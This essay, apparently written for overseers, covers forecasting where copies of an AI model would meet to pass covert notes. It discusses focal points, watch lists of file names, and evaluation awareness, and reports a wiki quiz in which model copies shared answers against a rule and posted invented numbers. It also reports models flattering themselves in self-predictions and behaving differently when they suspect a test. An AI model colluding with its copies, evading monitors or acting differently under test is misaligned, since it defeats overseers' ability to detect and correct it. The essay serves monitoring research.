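Asking the copies to look for a focal point made them coordinate less well. When Yuan and colleagues used Aharon's focal-point instructions, which told each copy to choose the option that stood out, the copies completed only 42.0% of the meeting games, even with identical lists. They did much better when told to work out a shared order themselves. With those instructions and one list reversed, the copies often sorted the targets by name, and they completed 93.3% of the games.

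An overseer who tests copies with a list should therefore check whether the deployed copies receive the items in the same order. If they do, the first item is a good candidate for the watch list. If they don't, the copies may agree much less often, or they may converge on whichever item comes first alphabetically.

### Copies that have to differ, and larger groups

In roughly 53,000 games, Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that the other players were running the same model. Scores can range from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 means that the players did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which every player follows the same strategy).

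Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The 11 smaller models varied much more. When the players had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

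These scores can't separate bias from coordination, because the experiment had no condition in which a model simply picked an action. The games that require different actions are more informative, since a model that always chose the same action would do badly in them.

GPT-5.6 Luna also did well in those games, which is surprising for two copies of one model. If two copies choose independently among eight options with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight on average, because a match is least likely when all the options are equally likely. In Sinishaw's game, two players using identical strategies shouldn't be able to score much above 0, so Luna's copies probably had a way to distinguish their roles. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough. Yuan and colleagues found that even a small difference can be enough. At temperature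 zero, two copies with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of the games in which they had to split up. Naming the copies A0 and A1 raised the figure to 92.7%.

Small labels like these also matter to an overseer who wants copies to meet less often, or who expects them to meet, because copies with different names may divide up places that identical copies would all have chosen.

Results for larger groups are much weaker. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams, with four to six players in total. In the coordination game with two actions, the best models scored only 0.13, and most scored below 0. With three actions, one of those models fell to −0.12, and nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game. The researchers suggest that a player finds it harder to predict how several teammates will split their choices than to predict what one partner will choose.

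That doesn't rule out a large group of copies finding the same web page. Cost kept the two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, out of the team games. The coordination game also rewarded teams for dividing their choices in similar proportions, which is more complicated than meeting in one place.

In a different kind of group game, the copies' similarity was the problem. Yuan and colleagues had five copies harvest from a shared resource, such as a fishery, that grows back unless they take too much. With ordinary instructions, each copy had no reason to hold back, and the resource lasted on average for about a quarter of the 12 rounds. Asking the copies to predict one another raised this only to about a third, because expecting the others to harvest gave each copy a reason to harvest first. An overseer could have predicted this behaviour quite well without learning anything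 about a focal point.

### Partners that are not copies

In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models agreed less often than copies of one model, but more often than people did. Agreement between different models is also uneven. In an informal test, five companies' reasoning models answered 75 short prompts, each trying to match the others' answers exactly. All five answered "pond" for a minor lake, but even the most successful model matched fewer than two of the other four on average.

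Two models can each be consistent and still choose differently from each other, as Qwen and Gemma did with the wiki titles that Tan and colleagues recorded. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which it is. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

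The light works only if both players give it the same meaning. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used it to mean a cat, which worked well when its partner was another copy of Gemini. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. Each model treated its own convention as the natural one. Without an agreement in advance, they would have done better to remove the wall.

Telling a model that its partner was a copy made this worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but it did so only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance. Instead it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

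Ballestero and colleagues found instead that the same information improved matching by 1.7 percentage points. The two results may not conflict, because their copies all answered the same question, whereas Alice and Bob had different roles and needed to arrive at two halves of one code. An overseer who finds that copies choose the same file name shouldn't assume that they would also agree on what a message in the file means.

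Models also differ in which clues they follow. In another of Hayler's games, the players could coordinate on either a lever that paid slightly more than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. The models wrote code to play both roles. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever. Each would be easy to predict after a few trials, but an overseer responsible for both models would need to watch both levers.

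It is unclear whether more capable models will agree better with strangers. Hayler and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option of removing the wall. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Newer results are more encouraging for cooperation, and so less reassuring for an overseer who hopes that different models will fail to coordinate. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on two benchmarks of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The agents wrote a strategy as code and improved it by playing against themselves. Copies that have to choose a meeting place on the spot may not get that practice.

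## Estimating what the copies would choose

Running fresh copies and counting their choices is easy. Most of the work is making the runs similar enough to deployment that the copies choose as they would there.

### Collecting the samples

The overseer starts by listing everything two copies would have to agree on before one could read what the other wrote. Suppose a company runs many copies of a model to tidy up its customers' spreadsheets, and each copy is supposed to work alone. One copy would have to decide to leave a note, and another would have to decide to look for one. Both would have to choose the same folder and file name. If the company empties the folder every night, the second copy would also have to look after the note is written and before the folder is next emptied.

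How often the copies act at all can matter more than whether they choose the same name. For example, one copy might leave a note in 30% of runs, another might look for one in 50%, and their folder and file name might match 25% of the time. If these choices are independent, the second copy finds the note in less than 4% of runs, but an overseer who measured only the names would expect 25%.

The folder and the file name should count as a single choice. Suppose half the copies write "notes.md" in the reports folder and the other half write "summary.txt" in the data folder. Two randomly chosen copies then match on both folder and name with probability 0.5. Multiplying the separate match probabilities for folder and name, which are 0.5 each, would give 0.25, because it ignores that each folder always goes with the same name.

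The next step is to list the places that the copies can both read and write. The list should reflect what the copies' permissions actually allow, which may be more than the developer intended. Tan and colleagues report that the agents that used a public wiki as a message board in 2026 were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

The prompts should come from real deployments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this to forecast misbehaviour. OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. An overseer interested in file names could cut each log just before a copy might save a note. The test would then include the files the copy had opened and the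 errors it had run into, which are hard to invent convincingly.

The overseer should also vary the wording, because small changes can have large effects. When Tan and colleagues deleted the sentence that forbade sharing answers, copies of Qwen3-32B posted four to six times as often, while copies of Gemma 3 27B posted less often. Names are particularly unstable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. They excluded such cases from their evaluation because they didn't expect anybody to be able to predict them. An overseer who needs to predict the name can't exclude them, but can average over many wordings.

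Karvonen and colleagues also built software that finds which part of a prompt causes a behaviour. It edits the prompt, samples new responses, and measures how much the behaviour changes. In one case, a model made up a file name because its instructions included "NO other text". Without that line, the model reported that the file was missing. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2.

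The copies should run with the same temperature, reasoning effort, tools and standing instructions as in deployment. If the deployed copies will have read different things, it is better to draw one sample from each of 200 contexts than 200 samples from one context. Keeping the contexts lets the overseer rerun them later with a predicted place closed.

Finally, the overseer has to compare the answers exactly as the system would. Some file systems treat "Notes.md" and "notes.md" as the same file and others don't.

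### What 200 samples can show

Suppose the overseer takes one sample from each of 200 contexts and gets these invented results. The folder is the same every time, and its file system is case-sensitive.

| File name | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| notes.md | 90 | 45% |
| handoff.md | 40 | 20% |
| Notes.md | 20 | 10% |
| shared_notes.md | 10 | 5% |
| 40 other names, once each | 40 | 20% |

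The four most common names account for 80% of the choices. These shares are approximate because they come from only 200 samples. The 45% share, for example, has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The squared shares add up to 0.256. The coordination index leaves out pairs of a sample with itself, which lowers the estimate to 0.252, so two copies would choose the same name about a quarter of the time. If the overseer had ignored capitalization, the first and third names would have counted as one, and the estimate would have risen to about 0.35.

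The names that appeared only once let us estimate how often a new sample would bring a name we haven't seen. If we set aside any one of the 200 samples, its name appears among the other 199 unless it is one of the 40 one-off names. So the next sample should bring a new name about 40 times in 200, or 20% of the time, with a rough 95% range of 14% to 26%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It is the number of options seen exactly once divided by the number of samples.

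Adding the 40 one-off names to the watch list would hardly help cover the missing 20%. To estimate how often the next sample will repeat one of them, the overseer can again set a sample aside and check whether its name appears exactly once among the rest. This only happens for names drawn twice, and there aren't any, so the estimate for all 40 names together is zero. The true figure is presumably a little higher, but most of the missing 20% belongs to names the overseer hasn't seen yet.

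The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same mixture of contexts that deployed copies will have. Suppose the overseer had instead taken 20 samples from each of ten customers' logs, and the copies put the customer's name in the file name every time. Each of the ten file names would appear 20 times. Because no name would appear exactly once, the estimate of unseen names would be 0%, yet an eleventh customer would almost certainly produce a new one. To avoid this mistake, the overseer can set aside one customer at a time and measure the share of that customer's samples whose file names don't appear in the other customers' samples. In this example the share is 100%. The watch list should then contain the naming pattern instead of the ten names.

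Even when the assumption holds, the estimate doesn't identify the missing names or guarantee that each is rare. A name that copies choose 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 200 samples. The estimate also covers only default salience, not precedent.

### Scoring the forecast

To test the forecast, the overseer holds back some contexts, writes down a probability for each name, and then checks which names copies choose in those contexts. The held-back contexts should be whole customers or whole weeks, because the forecast will look more accurate than it is if they are nearly identical to the contexts it was based on.

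The simplest score is the share of choices that the top *k* names catch. It tells the overseer how well a watch list of a given length would work. But it ignores the probabilities, so the overseer also needs a score that depends on them. Here are two invented forecasts and what the copies went on to choose:

| | notes.md | handoff.md | Notes.md | shared_notes.md | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
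| First forecast | 45% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Second forecast | 70% | 20% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Choices in new contexts | 40% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

Both forecasts rank the names in the same order, so in each the top name accounts for 40% of the copies' choices, the top two for 65%, and all four for 75%. But the second forecast put almost all of its probability on those four names, and a quarter of the copies chose something else.

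The log score penalises this. It is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the forecast gave to the choices that were made, and scores closer to zero are better. The first forecast scores −1.39 and the second −2.01, while a perfect forecast of these shares would have scored −1.36. A forecast that gives zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity, so every forecast needs an entry for "any other name". Williams and colleagues have a similar problem when they compare rates and one count is zero. They add a half to the number of cases and one to the number of samples, which turns 0 out of 200 into about 0.25%.

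A forecast's score should be compared with that of a simple baseline. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. Across GPT-5.4 and earlier releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like its predecessor worked about as well. The simulation beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average log score was no better. An overseer with a new list of names should likewise check whether it predicts the copies' choices better than last month's list does.

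### Choices that rarely show up in a sample

A copy's decision to write somewhere it shouldn't may be much rarer than its choice of any of these file names. If it happens once in 10,000 runs, 200 samples have a 98% chance of containing no cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt leads to the behaviour. Most prompts almost never do, but a few do fairly often, and a larger deployment is likely to include prompts with higher probabilities than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by about the same factor.

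For example, suppose the worst 1% of contexts lead to the behaviour at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst 0.1% lead to it at least 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the second is two-thirds of the first. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives −3.1 and −2.0, or probabilities of about 5% for the worst 0.01% of contexts and 13% for the worst 0.001%. So the worst of 100,000 contexts should lead to the behaviour about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the worst in a test of 1,000.

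Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. This is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but not to set a precise threshold. Because the forecast depends on only ten values, it also varies a good deal from one test set to another.

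Newer methods are designed to find rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then reweighting the results to match the original model. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful outputs that rare.

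More elaborate methods aren't always better. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of sampling the original model until it produces some real examples, then fine-tuning a copy on them. Even a good estimate applies only to the prompts used to make it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how often 12 models used extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts.

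### Asking the model, another model or a person

Sampling requires access to the model and to realistic prompts. It would be easier to ask the model what it would do, and a 2024 study gave some reason to hope this would work. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. They interpreted the results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model can predict things about its own behaviour that an outside observer with the same information couldn't.

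Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this more broadly with 12 models (some the same model with reasoning on or off) and nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model showed the behaviour in different situations and compared those rates with several kinds of forecast. A correlation of 1 means a forecast tracks the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't track them at all.

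| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Samples from the same model in similar, invented situations | 0.14 |
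| Other models' measured behaviour in the same situations | 0.53 |

A model's own account of what it would do was almost useless, and seeing the questions improved its predictions about itself no more than its predictions about AI agents in general. The accounts were also flattering. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, on any subject. An overseer who asks a copy whether it would leave notes for other copies should therefore expect it to understate the likelihood. It is better to ask what a capable AI agent would do.

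The low figure for samples from the same model came from invented situations that only resembled the real ones, so it is weak evidence against the sampling procedure. Measuring the model again in the real situations worked much better, which is a good reason to take prompts from deployment logs.

Other models' behaviour was the best predictor on average, though its accuracy varied widely. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where the models mostly cheated in the same situations, but −0.09 for one of the policy-following evaluations. Names are probably closer to the second case, since Qwen and Gemma rarely chose the same wiki title. So another model could suggest candidates for the watch list, but the overseer shouldn't trust its probabilities.

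Training can improve a model's predictions about itself, but it may also change the behaviour being predicted. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models partly learned to describe how they behaved before the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their response, and the models also improved on new kinds of prompts. The researchers don't claim that this reflects introspection, and they point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and check the response.

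There is also evidence that models have some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which models explained answers they had already given, and other models used the explanations to predict how the first models would answer related questions. A model's own explanation improved the predictions more than an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, even if that model was stronger. This doesn't necessarily contradict Blandfort and Pawar, who asked how often models would do something across many situations. A copy may be able to give a useful explanation of why it just chose "handoff.md" without knowing how often it would choose it. The overseer could therefore ask copies to explain their choices and use the answers to decide which prompts to test next.

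The evidence for people is less direct, but their favourites often differ from the models', as with New York and Paris. Aharon and colleagues found that telling models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people made them coordinate at least as well as people do. Without that instruction, the models evidently follow other clues, which a human forecaster would need to know.

People who have read a few dozen samples should do better, because records help any forecaster. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own record, its predictions correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted other models' behaviour from the same records. So the overseer's best forecast is the sample counts, and a person or another model is most useful for suggesting names and situations that the sample may have missed.

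### Prompts unlike the deployment

A forecast can fail because the prompts have changed or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions in which copies work. Williams and colleagues measured these two effects separately for GPT-5.4. To measure the effect of the prompts, they used the same test system to run GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and on older ones from GPT-5.2's. To measure the effect of the test system, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on its own conversations with its real behaviour.

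The test system caused most of the largest errors. In the worst case, the researchers forecast that in 1.7 out of 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual figure was 35.2. With a perfect test system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the responses, which they have since fixed.

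Tool use is hard to reproduce because what a copy does next depends on what it finds. A forecast of file names could be badly wrong if the test folder is empty and the real one isn't. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate tool results in employees' coding tasks. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

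An investigator without private logs can still make a rough forecast. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They haven't tested whether public data would work as well for agents that use tools.

### A model that suspects a test

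Copies may also choose differently if they suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can tell evaluation transcripts from those of real use well above chance. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". For simulated deployments, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

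Realistic prompts help, but newer models may still notice that they are being tested. These figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The last two rows come from deception and sabotage tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Runs | Share that mentioned a test |
|---|---|
| Original coding tasks, several models | 0.76% |
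| Replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

How much this matters depends on the share of samples that mention a test. Suppose 45% of samples choose "notes.md" and 9.6% mention a test. Even if suspicion determined every choice in that 9.6%, between 39% and 50% of the other samples would have chosen "notes.md", so the forecast would still be useful. If half the samples mention a test, the share of the others choosing "notes.md" could be anything from 0% to about 90%.

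This calculation misses copies that suspect a test without mentioning it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looked for this by examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%.

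Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, or change it in the same direction. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But Hsu and Arnesen found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a correct description had the opposite effect from an incorrect one.

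If this also applies to meeting places, the overseer should worry most about revealing the purpose of the test. A prompt such as "choose the same file name as the other copies" reveals it. It would be safer to give copies an ordinary task and record where they save their notes.

A quick check is to rerun some contexts with an extra line that mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a task where models often took a forbidden shortcut. Stating that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the test.

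### After a model update

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also behaved differently without the extra line, so an overseer can't assume that a forecast will still be accurate after an update. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked. In 8 of those 11, their simulation of the new model was more accurate than the old rate. In 6 of the 9 that changed less, the old rate was at least as accurate as the simulation. An old list of names is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the overseer can only check whether it still holds by sampling the new model.

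An overseer has reason to repeat the test even when the model hasn't been updated. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from edits to the standing instructions. The overseer should therefore draw new samples when those instructions or the available tools change, and occasionally even when nothing obvious has changed.

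## Extending the forecast from two copies to many

The match probability describes two copies, but a deployment may have hundreds. A copy looking for a note then only has to choose the same title as any one of the copies that wrote notes, so meetings can be common even when any two copies seldom match. In the wiki experiment that produced the titles about construction jobs, Tan and colleagues measured how quickly meetings become common as the group grows.

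### A quiz with a shared wiki

The copies take a four-question quiz, with one question per round. Each question is about the share of workers in construction jobs in a different US state. The researchers drew the answers at random, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers. In every round, half the copies have the answer (the holders) and the other half need it (the seekers).

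In each round, a copy can add text to one wiki page and then read one page before answering the question. The rules forbid sharing answers with other agents or using theirs. Copies learn from the prompt that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the other players are copies of the same model. In one game, two holders wrote the figure for Kansas on a page whose title restated the question. One seeker typed the same title and found the figure. Another looked under "Kansas", found an empty page and had to guess.

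Tan and colleagues count one chance to collude each time a seeker needs an answer, and one use each time the seeker answers correctly after reading a page where another copy wrote the value. The collusion rate is uses divided by chances. An alternative measure, the share of games with at least one use, tends to rise in larger games because they offer more chances. By that measure, Qwen3-8B already reaches 99% with 16 copies.

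Averaged over five models, the collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 copies and 56% with 128. Every model colluded more in its largest group than in its smallest.

### Why some models share more than others

With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Bigger models did not collude more. Among the four sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model (with 8 billion weights) colluded most in groups of four or more, and the 32B model colluded least in groups of every size.

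The Qwen models differed mainly in how often holders posted their answers. Holders posted in 86–96% of rounds for the 4B and 8B models, 40–46% for the 14B model and 3–7% for the 32B model. The 4B model's seekers used only 54–81% of the answers they found. A seeker's chance of choosing a title that another copy had written on varied less, from 0.14 to 0.34.

Tan and colleagues also compared 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. They ranked the models by their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning. Here are six of them:

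| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Collusion rate with the rule | Collusion rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 61.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 73.2% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 83.7% | 29.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.9% | 6.9% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

Without the rule, accuracy and collusion were not clearly related across the 14 models. With the rule, the more accurate models colluded less, but this trend is no longer statistically significant when four Claude models that hardly colluded are excluded.

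The two Claude models in the table had the same rate with the rule for different reasons. Copies of Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki even when nothing forbade sharing. Copies of Opus 4.6 were able to coordinate, and without the rule they settled on one page title and posted everything in their notes. (They were then breaking no rule, so this isn't evidence of bad intent.)

Gemma's copies colluded less without the rule against sharing answers. The rule itself may prompt copies to consider sharing them, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

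### What a watch list of titles would catch

Qwen3-8B's most common title, the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", repeats the question's wording. An overseer who had read the quiz might have guessed it without running any copies.

A watch list of the four titles given earlier for Qwen and Gemma, with each state's name filled in, would cover about 79% of Qwen's choices but at least 96% of the matches between two copies. The squared shares of the four titles add up to 0.293, and the full match probability is 0.303, so the other ten titles contribute only about 0.01.

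The same watch list covers all of Gemma's choices, and so every match between a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy.

Rare titles account for more of the successful searches in a larger group. Suppose there are 64 Qwen holders, all of them post, and the ten other titles are equally popular. A seeker that chooses one of the ten then has a 75% chance of finding a note from at least one holder. The four-title watch list would catch about 83% of the successful searches, compared with about 97% in pairs. As the group grows further, this figure falls towards 79%, the list's share of individual choices.

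### Predicting a group from pairs

Tan and colleagues predicted the collusion rate in larger groups from games with only two copies. Let *c* be the chance that one holder has posted the answer under the title that a particular seeker reads. It depends on how often holders post as well as on which titles they choose. If *h* holders act independently, the chance that none of them has posted there is (1 − *c*)ʰ. The chance that at least one has is

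1 − (1 − *c*)ʰ

The predicted collusion rate is this value averaged over the seekers and multiplied by the use rate, which is how often a seeker uses an answer it finds.

An overseer should apply the formula to each seeker before averaging. Suppose there are eight holders and seekers always use what they find. If *c* is 0.2 for every seeker, 83% of them find the answer. If *c* is 0.4 for half the seekers and 0 for the other half, the average is still 0.2, but only 49% find it. The overall success rate in pairs is 20% in both cases, so an overseer who looked only at that rate couldn't tell them apart.

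Adding holders makes the two cases differ even more. In the first, almost every seeker eventually finds the answer. In the second, at most half do, because the other half look under titles that no holder uses. The overseer therefore needs to know which titles seekers read as well as which ones holders write on.

### When seekers post guesses

A seeker may also find a wrong answer. Some models' seekers wrote made-up numbers on the wiki, and other seekers copied them. With 16 copies, seekers gave another copy's wrong number in 22% of chances for Qwen3-4B, 20% for Qwen3-14B, and less than 2% for Qwen3-8B.

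Tan and colleagues correct for this by treating pages with and without guesses separately. In their example, two holders each have a 30% chance of having posted under the seeker's title, so the seeker finds at least one true answer 51% of the time. One other copy without the answer has a 50% chance of having posted a guess there. The use rate is 80%.

If the page has no guess, the calculation is the same as before, and this case contributes 0.8 × 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.204. If there is a guess, the method assumes the seeker takes one of the numbers on the page at random. One true answer beside one guess contributes 0.42 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.105, and two true answers beside one guess contribute 0.09 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.030. The total is 0.339, compared with 0.408 if we ignore guesses.

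Without the correction, the prediction was much too high for some models, by up to 24 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 34 points for Qwen3-14B. But an overseer who mainly wants to know whether copies will find one another's notes should leave the correction out, since a copy that reads a wrong number has still found a note.

### How well the prediction works

The table compares predicted and measured collusion rates. The two-copy rates are all measured.

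| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies, predicted | 16 copies, measured | 128 copies, predicted | 128 copies, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0% | 37.3% | 38.4% | 38.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5% | 31.3% | 22.0% | 45.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 93.2% |

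For these five models, the median error was at most 2 points in groups of up to 16. Tan and colleagues also tested nine further models, groups without the rule, and groups that mixed two models. Across all 50 groups of up to 16 copies, the measured rate fell within the prediction's 95% interval 45 times. The largest error was 9.3 points, for Qwen3-14B, as shown in the table.

This accuracy depends on running the pairs under the same conditions as the larger group. Each copy's notes included two states that the quiz never asked about, and removing one of them raised the share of Qwen3-8B's titles that went to the favourite from 46.5% to 61.5%. In another test, the researchers used pairs in which each copy held four of eight answers to predict the rate for a group of 32 in which each held only one. They predicted 51%, but measured 61.7%.

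The prediction also works for groups that mix models, as long as the overseer has pairs from each model. All 11 mixtures of Qwen3-8B and Gemma came within 2.6 points of the prediction. A group with four copies of each model colluded in 44.8% of opportunities, compared with an average of 55.5% for groups of eight copies of one model. Copies in the mixed group mostly found pages written by copies of the same model, so each model's four copies behaved much like a separate group of four. Qwen's seekers colluded in 39.8% of opportunities, compared with 36.9% in a group of four Qwen copies alone, and Gemma's colluded in 49.8%, compared with 52.0% in a group of four Gemma copies alone.

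Mixing models doesn't always have this effect, even when they come from different developers. Qwen3-32B matches Gemma with probability 0.45, higher than the 0.36 for two copies of Qwen3-32B, though its copies posted so rarely that this comes from only 189 titles. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which come from the same family, match with probability only 0.027. The overseer should compare the titles before relying on a mixture to keep copies apart.

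### Why larger groups share more than predicted

With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. With 64 and 128 copies, the prediction was off by a median of 7 points.

One possible reason is that the sample of pairs misses rare titles, so the estimate of *c* for them is zero. If one holder in 100 posts under such a title, a seeker reading it in a group with 64 holders would find the answer 47% of the time. But missing titles should make the prediction too low in every round, and for Gemma and Qwen3-8B it was too low only in the second and fourth.

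The holders in those rounds had been seekers in the first round, so they had read a page before they first had an answer to post. In a large group, that page often contained dozens of notes. Gemma's copies were more likely to post their own answers after seeing more notes. Of these copies, 38% did so after reading a page with 16–31 notes, and 68% after reading one with 32–63. This suggests they were following precedent.

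Tan and colleagues tested this after writing down their prediction and success criteria. They took the page that copies had written in the first round of a 64-copy game and placed it on the wiki before a two-copy game. Of the Gemma copies that read the page, 62.8% posted their own answer in the second round, compared with 19.5% when the researchers planted nothing and 67.3% in the original 64-copy games. With a page from a 32-copy game, 42.1% posted, close to the 40.0% in the original 32-copy games. Since only two copies were playing, the page must have caused the increase.

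The planted answers raised posting to 42.0% when they gave the value the reader needed and to 65.0% when they were about a different state. The copies therefore weren't simply returning a favour, since the answers they needed should then have had the larger effect. The wording mattered too. Posting didn't rise when the notes contained only the state's name and the number, and it rose by only 17.6 points when Gemma's copies read 32 notes that the researchers had written. An overseer who wants to measure precedent should therefore use real notes from earlier copies.

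Precedent worked differently in Qwen3-8B. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies that found only their own note on the first page they read stopped using the wiki, compared with none of the 28 that found a note from the other copy. In a group of 128, almost every copy finds somebody else's note, so only 1% gave up on the wiki when they later needed an answer, compared with 23% in pairs. Adjusting for this raises the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the forecast's error, so the close fit is weaker evidence than the results from the planted pages.

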